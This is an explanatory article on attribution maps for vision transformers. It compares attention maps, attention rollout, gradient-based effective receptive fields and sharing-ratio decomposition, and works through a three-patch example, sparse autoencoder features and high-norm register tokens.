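# Effective receptive field attribution in vision transformers, compared with gradient, relevance-propagation and perturbation methods

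## How a vision transformer processes an image, and what an attribution map claims

An attribution map scores each part of an image by how much it contributed to a number that a neural network computed from the image. The number can be the network's final score for a class such as "dog", or the strength of a single feature inside the network. For an internal feature, researchers call the map the feature's effective receptive field, meaning the part of the image that actually influenced the feature, as opposed to everything that could have.

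Such maps are especially useful for vision transformers, a type of network that many current systems use to encode images, because something at one position in the image can activate a feature at another. For example, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a "Despair" feature that fired most strongly on a patch of background floor, and traces it to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

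Different methods of computing an attribution map often give different results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. Judging between the methods requires knowing how the network processes an image.

### From patches to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the transformer, a network designed for text, to pieces of images with as few changes to the network as possible. It cuts the image into square patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned matrix then turns each patch's pixel values into a vector of fixed length, 768 numbers in the "Base" model. This vector is the patch's token, and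 every later layer updates it.

The network adds a learned position vector to each token, since nothing else in the design records where a patch came from. It also puts an extra token, called the class token, in front of the others. This token starts as a learned vector and does not correspond to any patch. At the end of the network, the classifier takes only the class token as input, so any information used in the prediction must have reached that token.

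The tokens pass through a stack of layers: 12 in the Base model, 24 in Large and 32 in Huge. Each layer has two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If z stands for all the tokens together, a layer computes

z′ = z + Attention(LayerNorm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LayerNorm(z′))

and hands z″ to the next layer.

The "z +" at the start of the first line is the residual connection, which adds a block's output to the token instead of overwriting it. After several layers, a token therefore equals its starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes this running sum as the residual stream, a shared channel that all blocks read from and write to. This matters for attribution because a token always retains a trace of its own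 patch, however much the blocks add to it.

Before a block processes each token, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The divisor depends on all the entries, so changing one slightly alters the others. For a fixed input, though, the step is close to a linear map with a single scaling factor, so Barez and colleagues leave it out of their equations.

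The MLP consists of two learned matrices with a nonlinear function between them. It processes each token separately, with the same weights, so only attention can move information from one patch to another.

### How attention mixes the image

An attention block computes three vectors from each token by multiplying it with three learned matrices. These are the query, the key and the value. To update token i, the block takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j, including i itself, and divides by a constant (8 in the Base model). This gives one score per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so that the weights are all positive and sum to one. The output for token i is the average of all the value vectors under these weights:

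output of token i = sum over j of (weight of j for i) × (value of j)

The block does this several times in parallel (12 in the Base model). Each parallel computation, called a head, has its own matrices, and a further matrix combines the results.

A patch can therefore affect another token in two ways. Its value is part of the weighted average, and its key affects the attention weights, which determine how much each token's value contributes. Attribution methods differ considerably in how they treat the effect of the key.

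Since an exponential is never zero, every token gives some weight to every other token, so a single attention layer is enough for any patch to influence any token. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for vision, each layer combines only neighbouring positions, so distant parts of the image can interact only after many layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues checked whether vision transformers use their ability to attend across the image by measuring the average distance over which each head gathers information. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended to most of the image while others attended locally, and the distance grew with depth. A positive weight may still be tiny, so we can't infer much from a patch's ability to influence a token about whether it did so in a particular image. Attribution maps are meant to provide that information.

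The design described above dates from 2020. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) observes that its core has hardly changed since, and that recent vision-language models such as SigLIP-2 and Qwen3-VL still encode images with essentially the original version. The paper's updated model uses a simpler normalisation that skips subtracting the mean, also normalises queries and keys, encodes relative positions inside the attention scores, and adds four "register" tokens that, like the class token, correspond to no patch. It still alternates attention and MLP layers, so an attribution method built for the original needs only adjustments for the new parts.

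### Features inside a token

A token in the Base model is a list of 768 numbers, called neurons. Studying these neurons one at a time usually doesn't reveal what the token represents, because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) shows a neuron in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, that responds to objects ranging from cellphones to rulers.

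One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on synthetic data and found that they can store more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely present. Each feature then corresponds to a direction in activation space that involves many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features. That this happens in large models is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

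If features are directions, one needs a way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the token vectors of one layer. Its encoder computes

z = ReLU(W(h − b))

Here h is a token's vector, z now means the list of features rather than the tokens, b is a learned offset, and W is a learned matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying by a row measures how far the token points in that row's direction. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a feature is either off or "fires" with a positive strength. A decoder then tries to rebuild h from z. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the sum of the entries of z, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each token with few active features. There are usually many more features than numbers in the token's vector. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders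 for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used 24,576 features for a CLIP model with 768-number tokens. One fires on car accidents, plane crashes, cartoon crashes and damaged metal in general. Another fires on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina.

The evidence that such features are easier to interpret than neurons is fairly strong. Pach and colleagues scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are. About 90% of SAE features scored higher than the original neurons even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had neurons, so the gain does not come only from having more features. People shown pairs of image sets agreed with the score 79% of the time, and over 93% of the time when the two scores were far apart. However, those autoencoders worked mostly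 on class tokens. Better evidence for features across all tokens comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which the researchers and 16 people from outside the field blindly rated features and neurons from every layer. Both groups found the features more interpretable at every depth, although less so in the middle layers, where many features represented things like the narrow space between two objects.

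In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of features may never fire. Barez and colleagues also report that often fewer than half of the features recur when the same autoencoder is retrained from a different random start, so an attribution map can be correct about a feature that a second autoencoder would not have found. SAE features are useful for describing a network, but they are not necessarily the units it computes with.

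The autoencoder encodes each token separately, so every feature has a strength at every token. Arranging these strengths on the grid of patches produces an activation map, which shows where the feature fires. If a feature fires at a patch that does not contain the evidence for it, earlier attention layers must have moved that information there, because the autoencoder moves nothing between tokens.

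### An example with three patches

This can happen in a single attention step, as a small example shows. An image has three patches, A, B and C, and each token is one number instead of 768. A is 2, B is 1 and C is 0. One attention head updates token C. The query at C is the same whatever C's number is, and it gives each patch a weight proportional to 2 raised to the patch's number. (A softmax does this if each score is the number times the natural logarithm of 2.) Each patch's value is its number. The example leaves out LayerNorm, the MLP and positions.

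| Patch | Number (also its value) | 2 to that power | Attention weight at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4/7 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2/7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1/7 |

The weighted average is 4/7 × 2 + 2/7 × 1 + 1/7 × 0 = 10/7, or about 1.43. The residual connection adds C's own content, which is 0, so token C holds 1.43. A feature with W = 1 and b = 0 therefore has strength ReLU(1.43) = 1.43 at C.

The feature fires at C, but all of its content came from A and B. C still affects the result because it takes up a seventh of the attention, which would otherwise go to A and B. A and B affect the result through both their values and the attention weights, and their effects depend on each other. If B held 2 instead of 1, the weights would be 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, so A's weight would fall from 4/7 to 4/9 even though A had not changed.

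### What an attribution map claims

Sarpong and Commey define attribution for a model that turns an input with d parts into a single number, the target. An attribution method returns d scores, one per part, that divide the credit for the target. In the example, the target is 1.43 and an attribution map consists of three scores, for A, B and C. The target can be at the end of the network or in the middle. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, apply the same definition to internal features. For a feature k in an image I, their "instance-specific effective receptive field" lists the attribution of every pixel or patch p to the feature's strength.

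An attribution map indicates which parts of the image mattered, not what the network did with them. It also doesn't automatically show causation, although Han and colleagues call their maps causal. Sarpong and Commey reserve that word for what would happen if someone intervened on the input, and they note that most attribution methods compute something weaker. The causal label therefore needs support from experiments that change the image.

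An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what the model used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. It gives the example of a text classifier whose heat map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These maps would help users make better decisions, because the more plausible maps accompany the correct answers, but users would learn nothing from them about how the classifier works. So people cannot test faithfulness by looking at a map, since they don't already know what the model used. A heat map that highlights the dog in an image may be faithful, or it may only match what the viewer expected.

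Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that heat maps rely on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. The three-patch example violates this assumption, since B's number affects how much of A gets through. One score per patch can therefore only be a summary that loses some information. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method can be faithful enough for a given model or kind of input.

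That leaves open what "contributed" should mean, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method settles this without assumptions. Researchers assign evidence in four main ways. The one that needs the least computation is to read the activations directly and treat the places where a feature fires, or where attention weights are high, as the places that matter. Gradient methods measure how much the target would change if a patch changed very slightly. Relevance propagation starts from the target's value and passes it backward through the network, dividing it at each operation among that operation's inputs. Removal methods replace patches with something neutral, such as grey, run the network again and measure how much the target changes.

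## Reading activations and attention weights directly

The direct approach is to look at a feature's activation map or, for a prediction, usually at the class token's attention weights. One forward pass gives both exactly, with no need to choose a rule for dividing credit or a replacement for missing patches.

Activation maps would be good explanations if features usually fired on the thing they represent, and there is some evidence that most do. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained SAEs on the last layer of three CLIP models and tested whether activations stay on the same image content when the crop shifts. For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most and cropped each one twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch. They measured how far the activation moved within the area both crops share. In CLIP L/14, 27,887 of 32,768 features (85%) stayed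 roughly in place. The share was about 70% in the other two models, but the percentages are not strictly comparable because each model had its own cutoff.

The stable features also carry much of the information about what is where in a scene. Ro and colleagues trained a linear model to label each part of a scene from L/14's tokens. Removing the stable features lowered its score from 26.7 to 13.9, while removing the others lowered it only to 26.4.

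This evidence is indirect because a one-patch shift moves the whole scene together. A feature that fires on part of the floor because of pills elsewhere could keep firing on the same part of the floor and pass the test. Ruling this out requires comparing the activation map with the feature's effective receptive field.

### How researchers interpret SAE features

Researchers usually rank images by a feature's highest activation on any patch, then mark the patches in the top images where the feature activates most strongly. A person names the feature from the marked patches. Stevens and colleagues start from patches that the user selects in one image. Their tool adds up each feature's activation over those patches, keeps the strongest features, and retrieves other images that activate them, with the patches shaded by activation strength. Ro and colleagues describe a related tool, PatchSAE,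 which sorts features by how they activate within a class and across a dataset, then removes features to test how classification changes.

Kim and colleagues made the largest effort of this kind, annotating 200 features per layer in three models, about 6,600 in total. They showed annotators the top patch and the top class as well as the top image, because the image alone was harder to interpret. Their examples suggest that activation maps are more trustworthy in early layers. One feature in the first layer fires on L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid but not on corners split across patches, so its evidence must lie mostly within the patch where it fires. A feature in a deeper layer fires on the foreheads of many different animals. A patch of fur is hard to recognise as a forehead without the eyes and ears around it, so the evidence for this feature probably extends beyond the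 patches the map marks.

The images that activate a feature most can also mislead about what it represents. Stevens and colleagues looked for a counterpart to CLIP's "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on images without labels or captions. They found a feature that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were of lamps.

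To test their interpretations, Stevens and colleagues change a feature's strength, rebuild the token from the altered features, add back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and run the rest of the model. Suppressing a "sand" feature, for example, removes sand from the model's labelling of a scene without changing the labels of other objects. This is good evidence of how the feature affects later computations, but it doesn't show which part of the image activated the feature.

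Features extracted from class tokens have no activation map to read, because the class token has no position in the image. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) extracts such features and matches them across training by comparing their strengths over a set of images. These strengths show which images contain the evidence for a feature, but not where it is.

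### Attention maps and attention rollout

Attention weights connect the class token to places in the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) says people use them as explanations because they directly represent interactions between tokens. The standard attention map is the class token's last-layer attention weights, averaged over the heads and arranged on the patch grid.

A last-layer map leaves out all the mixing in earlier layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020 for text models, tries to include it. Let A₁ to A_L be the attention matrices of the L layers, averaged over heads, where row i holds the weights that token i gives to every token. Rollout computes

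R = (A_L + I)/2 × … × (A₂ + I)/2 × (A₁ + I)/2

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection. Dividing by two makes every row sum to one again. Multiplying the matrices adds up all the paths from an input patch to a later token. The class token's row of R is the map for the prediction. The map for a feature at a given token is that token's row of the product up to the feature's layer.

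Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight by convention, regardless of how much the attention block adds to a token.

### What these maps leave out

In the three-patch example, patches A, B and C hold the values 2, 1 and 0, and attention at C outputs 1.43. The last column of the table shows how much each patch adds to that output, which is its attention weight times its value.

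| Patch | Raw attention from C | One-layer rollout | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.14 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0 |

Raw attention ranks the patches correctly, but it scores A only twice as high as B when A adds four times as much, and it gives C a positive score even though C adds nothing. Rollout halves the attention weights and adds the remaining half to C's score, so it ranks C first. The residual connection carries C's content forward at full strength, but that content is zero, and rollout never uses the values. An activation map also highlights C, because the feature is active there. The example is extreme, because real tokens are rarely close to zero, but the same error occurs whenever a token receives a lot of attention and has a small value vector.

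Attention weights also don't show the sign of a contribution. Suppose B's value were −1 while its key, and so its attention weight, stayed the same. The output would fall to 0.86, and B's contribution to the feature would be negative. B's attention score would still be 0.29, because a softmax produces only positive numbers.

Neither kind of attention map includes the MLP blocks, which do much of the network's computation. The maps also don't depend on the target. If a picture contains a dog and a cat, rollout gives the same map for both classes, because the attention matrices don't change with the class being explained. This is a serious limitation for SAE features, because all the features that fire at one token in one layer get the same map.

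Sarpong and Commey report a more general objection from research on text models, that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can still be one plausible explanation among several. The model did use the observed weights, but the objection means that a large weight may have made little difference to the result.

### Tokens that hold information from elsewhere

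Reading a map patch by patch also assumes that each token still represents its own patch, which can be badly wrong in late layers. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed that DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots on empty background. The tokens at these spots have an unusually large norm (vector length). In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, and these tended to be on patches that looked just like their neighbours.

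To find out what such tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. The linear models predicted a token's position in the image correctly 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens and 22.8% for high-norm tokens. Accuracy at identifying types of aircraft was 17.1% with ordinary tokens and 79.1% with high-norm tokens, not far below the class token's 87.3%. The researchers concluded that the network learns to detect uninformative patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. They then trained models with a few register tokens to hold this information instead, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared.

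Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, reproduced the main results and found high-norm tokens in some small models too. In one DINOv2 model, the attention maps also had bright spots at tokens with ordinary norms, so checking norms will not catch every misleading spot. The pattern was different in Swin and PVT, two designs that process images at several resolutions. PVT's high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for classifying the image.

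Experiments that intervene on the network show that these high-norm tokens are only weakly tied to the content of their patches. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the tokens to fewer than ten neurons in an MLP block of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. By copying those neurons' activations to other positions, they could move the high-norm tokens anywhere in the image, even arranging them in the shape of a heart, or move them out of the image into an added token that needed no training. Switching the neurons off reduced ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model does need the stored information somewhere.

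Ma, Garg and Lucey looked for an earlier cause in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026). In a 24-layer DINOv2 model, the affected background patches first attended strongly to the class token, peaking at layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its own attention on them around layers 18 to 20. When they blocked patches from attending to the class token, the average norm of the affected tokens fell by 76%, from 523 to 124. This is strong evidence that attention to the class token helps cause the high norms, but 124 is still more than twice the norm of other background tokens, so something else must contribute. The MLP neurons that Jiang and colleagues found are an obvious candidate.

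In CLIP L/14, the SAE features that moved around in Ro and colleagues' cropping test were over 60 times as active on high-norm tokens as on other tokens. The high-norm tokens also changed place when the crop shifted by one patch. For this minority of features, the bright spot on an activation map is a poor guide to where the evidence was.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, disagree that high-norm tokens hold global information. They trained sparse autoencoders on the top 2.37% of tokens by norm and found features for texture and background. Suppressing the most active of these features changed the model's output by only 0.31%. However, they studied one layer of the small DINOv2 model, and neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found real outliers in that model, so the top 2.37% are probably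 ordinary tokens with relatively high norms.

Registers don't fully restore the link between tokens and patches. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found that the patch token most similar to the class token lay on the labelled object in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers and 68.4% for a convolutional network. They also found that masking more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy, while masking the least similar ones reduced it sharply. The model therefore didn't need the pixels of most of the tokens that best matched the class token.

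Registers can even make attention maps more misleading. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, restricted the class token's last attention step to either the patches or the registers in DINOv2 models with registers. In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same output as the full model. In the largest, the registers alone came closer than the patches did. For one image with a clean and sensible-looking attention map, the output from the patches alone was essentially unrelated to the full output (cosine similarity −0.009). The information in the registers originally came from the image, but the last layer's map can't show which parts it came from.

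### Testing attention as an explanation

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) checks whether the sign of an explanation's score matches the direction of the input's effect on the model's answer. The faithfulness violation test removes the input part with the largest score and measures the model's confidence in its answer. If the score is positive and the confidence rises, the result counts as a violation, because the removed part was lowering the model's confidence.

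Raw attention failed in 31% and 28% of cases on two text datasets and in 40% on an image question-answering dataset. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how the answer responds to a small change in that weight, cut the failure rate to between 2% and 6%. Liu and colleagues emphasise that gradients supply the sign that raw attention lacks. In their results, the gradient's size appears to matter about as much, since using only the sign left failures in 16 to 27% of cases and using only the size left them in 7 to 25%.

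Attention weights were never meant to show whether a region counts for or against an answer, so the test is unfair to maps used only to show where the model gathered information. But people usually take a highlighted region as support for the answer, and for that use an error rate of around a third is a real problem. The test did not include vision transformers that classify images, so the exact rates may not apply to them.

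Later work has mostly tried to improve attention maps by combining them with other quantities. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) tested methods that replace the attention matrices in rollout with richer per-layer scores. Some of these produced almost blank maps, because multiplying many small numbers across layers drives the scores towards zero. Plain rollout has had mixed results on image classifiers. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), it beat last-layer attention on a small vision transformer, but a method that hides parts of the image beat both on a second dataset. A more common fix follows from the result of Liu and colleagues. Gradient attention rollout, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes, weights the attention matrices by the gradient of the chosen class before combining the layers, so that "dog" and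 "cat" get different maps.

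## Effective receptive fields, from an average over images to a map for one image

The term "effective receptive field" comes from work on convolutional networks, where it meant how far a unit's sensitivity reaches on average over many images. Researchers still use it that way, but they also use it for the map of one feature on one image.

### The region a unit could depend on

The theoretical receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that could affect it at all. In a convolutional network this depends only on the design. Each output of a layer depends on a window of k neighbouring positions in the layer below (the kernel size), and the window moves by s positions from one output to the next (the stride). For a network of L layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width

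r = 1 + sum over layers l of (k_l − 1) × (s_1 × … × s_(l−1))

Pixels outside a unit's receptive field cannot change its value. Three layers with a kernel size of 3 and a stride of 1 give a field 7 pixels wide. If the first layer has a stride of 2 instead, the field is 11 pixels wide.

In deep networks, the receptive field soon becomes larger than the image. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) lists widths of 427 pixels for Wide-ResNet-50-2 and 1,451 pixels for ResNet-152, two convolutional networks that have similar accuracy and usually process images 224 pixels wide.

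In a vision transformer, the theoretical receptive field covers the whole image after the first attention layer. From then on it is the same for every token, feature and image, so it can't be used to identify which patches mattered. Swin and other designs that restrict attention to local windows are an exception, because their fields grow over several layers.

### Measuring influence with a derivative

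Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined the effective receptive field as the region containing the pixels with a non-negligible impact on a unit. They measured impact by the partial derivative

∂y / ∂x_ij

Here y is the unit at the centre of the output and x_ij is the pixel in row i and column j. The derivative is the rate at which y changes with respect to that pixel. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass. The researchers set the signal to 1 at the centre of the output and 0 everywhere else, then passed it back to the image.

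Their main result is that the influence forms roughly a bell curve around the centre. A simple example is a one-dimensional network in which each output adds two neighbouring inputs. The derivative of the final output with respect to a pixel equals the number of paths between them. After four layers, the counts across the five pixels are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so the middle pixel has six times the influence of a pixel at the edge. With more layers, the counts approach a Gaussian. The same holds for any positive kernel weights that sum to one, because the derivative is then the probability that independent random steps, one per layer, add up to the pixel's position, and the central limit theorem applies to that sum.

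The spread of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. For n layers with equal weights and kernel size k, the standard deviation is

√( n (k² − 1) / 12 )

With a kernel size of 3, the effective receptive field has a standard deviation of about 4 pixels after 25 layers and about 8 pixels after 100, while the theoretical field grows from 51 to 201 pixels. The effective field therefore takes up a smaller share of the theoretical field in deeper networks. Luo and colleagues measured this in artificial networks with n layers and found that the effective size grew as n to the power 0.56 and its share of the theoretical field changed as n to the power −0.43, close to the predicted exponents of 0.5 and −0.5.

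The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, such as identical weights in every layer, that trained networks don't satisfy. Training also changes the effective field. In a network for labelling street scenes, with a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels, the effective field grew from about 100 to almost 150 pixels across during training.

The bell curve comes from repeatedly applying a small, fixed window, so there is no reason to expect it in a transformer, where attention has no window and its weights change with the image. The definition of the effective receptive field still applies, since backpropagation works in both kinds of network.

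In any network with nonlinear steps, the derivative also depends on the image. Luo and colleagues wanted to describe networks rather than individual images, so they reported most results as averages over inputs.

### Averaged plots for vision transformers

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, adapted the procedure to vision transformers. They take the final token of the central patch and average its entries to get a single number, Y. They compute the derivative of Y with respect to every pixel and average it over the three colour channels. Next they set negative values to zero, so that these don't cancel positive ones, and average the maps over many images:

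R = average over images of ReLU( average over colours of ∂Y/∂x )

For a standard vision transformer, R has a bright central patch and faint values elsewhere, slightly higher near the centre. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) attribute the bright centre to the residual connections. They averaged absolute gradients over all channels and 32 images, and found that the central patch mattered far less when they measured just before an attention block's residual connection. They also found that the receptive fields became much more global about halfway through the transformer, but grew gradually in ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks.

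Such plots work well for showing the average effect of a network's design or training. When Kim and colleagues replaced the learned position information with random values, nearby patches no longer had more influence than distant ones, so the preference for neighbours comes from that learned information and not from attention alone. A larger transformer had a wider field than a smaller one, but only after training. Similarly, *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that fields look alike across the layers of an untrained transformer but widen with depth in a trained one. The plots in *SF-Mamba* (2026) also show that a network that processes patches only from top to bottom makes little use of the image below the position being computed.

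Finer comparisons between models are less reliable because researchers compute the plots differently. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) takes the logarithm of the summed positive gradients and divides each map by its own maximum, which makes faint influence easier to see, while *SF-Mamba* squares the gradients, which has the opposite effect. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adds up the positive activations in the central two-by-two block of positions, keeps only the positive gradients and averages over 50,000 images. From these maps, it describes DeiT-S, a small vision transformer of nearly standard design, as concentrated around the centre, and credits its own model with "stronger global perception". *MFil-Mamba* (2026) describes the field of DeiT-S as centred but global. It also calls Swin's field local, while Kim and colleagues found it wider than that of a standard vision transformer. These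 disagreements could come from differences in layer, model size and method, which make it hard to compare field sizes across papers.

Another weakness of Kim and colleagues' recipe is that it uses the final tokens after LayerNorm, which makes each token's entries average to zero before applying the learned scales and shifts. If the scales were all equal, Y would be the same for every image and all its derivatives would be zero. The plot therefore depends on how the scales differ between entries, which has no obvious connection to how much the token relies on each patch.

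A wide field does not mean a better model either. *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (2022) measured the size of the central square containing half of the total gradient, and found no strong correlation between that size and object detection accuracy. *Dead Pixel Test* found no consistent relation between field size and classification accuracy in convolutional networks.

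For interpreting features, the main problem with averaging is that it removes the effect of what is in the picture. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports an experiment with images shrunk to 128 pixels and placed in different corners of a black frame 224 pixels wide. DeiT-S classified 62.9% correctly, with almost no variation between corners, while ResNet50 classified only 5.4% correctly. The transformer's later layers attended to the picture wherever it was. An average centred on the middle patch blurs such shifts in attention into a faint background. Kim and colleagues average over images because a map from a single image depends so strongly on that image, but a map meant to explain why the "Despair" feature fired on a patch of floor in one photograph should show that dependence.

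*Schema Inference for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) proposes a measure that doesn't use gradients, and states that the measure of Luo and colleagues cannot be applied directly to transformers. It disturbs one token at a time with a random vector and finds the closest token whose disturbance changes a chosen token by less than a threshold. The size of the field is the average distance to that token. Its objection to the earlier measure seems too strong, since other researchers had already backpropagated through vision transformers. A single distance also can't describe a feature whose evidence lies in a few patches on the other side of the image.

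### Dividing a vector among its sources

In *Respect the Model*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2024) built effective receptive fields for single images. Their method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), explains the whole vector at one position rather than its neurons separately. In the convolutional networks they studied, this vector contains all the channel values at that position, and its equivalent in a transformer would be a token.

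Suppose a vector v is the sum of partial contributions u_1, u_2 and so on, each computed from one position in the layer below. In a convolutional layer, u_i is the vector at position i multiplied by the kernel weights, plus part of the layer's constant term. (Longer input vectors get a larger part of the constant.) The sharing ratio of position i is

μ_i = (u_i · v) / ‖v‖²

This is the inner product of the partial contribution with the full vector, divided by the full vector's squared length. It measures how much of v's length comes from u_i. Because the contributions add up to v, the ratios add up to one:

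sum of μ_i = (sum of u_i) · v / ‖v‖² = v · v / ‖v‖² = 1

For example, contributions of (2, 2) and (1, −1) add up to v = (3, 1), whose squared length is 10. Their inner products with v are 8 and 2, so the ratios are 0.8 and 0.2. A contribution that points away from v gets a negative ratio.

To turn these ratios into a map, Han and colleagues start with the input. The field of a pixel is a map with 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else. The field of any later vector is a weighted sum of the fields in the layer below:

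ERF of v_j = sum over i of μ_(i→j) × ERF of v_i

Across all layers, the recursion multiplies the ratios along each path from a pixel to the vector and adds up the products. Attention rollout combines paths the same way, but uses attention weights where SRD uses a measure of what each position added. Each pixel's map and each set of ratios sum to one, so each field also sums to one.

Han and colleagues compute the ratios before the ReLU, because afterwards they can't recover what contributed to the neurons it switched off. To show that these neurons matter, they recorded which neurons were on and off for each image, then imposed the same pattern while the network processed an empty image. Accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 57.5% for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and from 74.4% to 56.9% for ResNet50. The pattern of active and inactive neurons therefore contains much of the information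 about an image.

The published scores for SRD are on these two convolutional networks. One test blanks random sets of pixels and correlates the fall in the class score with the attribution those pixels received. The best version of SRD reached 0.206 on VGG16 and 0.142 on ResNet50, compared with 0.199 and 0.135 for the next best method. The leads are small, and the correlations are low for every method. SRD's maps also use gradients to weight the final layer's fields for each class, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the sharing ratios.

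Attention complicates extending the method to other architectures, which Han and colleagues describe as "straightforward". The method requires each partial contribution to depend on only one position. In the three-patch example, where A, B and C hold 2, 1 and 0, B's number affects the attention weight on A, so the output can't be split into such contributions. Treating the attention weights as constants makes a split possible, but ignores the patches' effect on those weights. With constant weights, A contributes 1.14 and B contributes 0.29 to the total of 1.43, giving ratios of 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C.

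SRD also produces one field per vector, so all the SAE features that fire at a token would get the same map, as they do with rollout. In the example with (3, 1), the ratios of 0.8 and 0.2 are wrong for a feature that reads only one entry. A feature that reads the first entry receives 2 from the first source and 1 from the second, while one that reads the second entry receives 2 and −1, so the second source lowers its activation.

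### A map for one feature on one image

The solution is to explain the feature's activation instead of the whole vector. Han and colleagues did this in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, the paper with the "Despair" example. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim and colleagues write the resulting map, the instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF), as a set of patches paired with their scores:

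iERF_k(I) = { (p, A(p | z_k, I)) : p in I }

Here z_k is the strength of feature k on image I, p is a pixel or patch, and A(p | z_k, I) is the contribution to that strength attributed to p. The notation does not specify the token at which z_k is measured. For the "Despair" feature, that token is the patch of floor where the feature fires most strongly, and choosing another could give a different map.

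Luo and colleagues' definition uses the derivative to measure influence, while the new definition leaves the choice of attribution method, A, open. For A, Han and colleagues used plain gradients, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one), KernelSHAP (which estimates each patch's effect from many partly hidden versions of the image) and AttnLRP (a form of relevance propagation with rules for attention). They call the methods "plug-and-play replacements" for one another.

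Occlusion would also fit the definition, and researchers used it before the gradient version existed. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) covered parts of an image and recorded how much a unit's activation changed. The resulting map for each image was effectively an iERF, though they did not call it that. They then centred these maps on the unit's position and averaged them over images to get an "empirical" receptive field.

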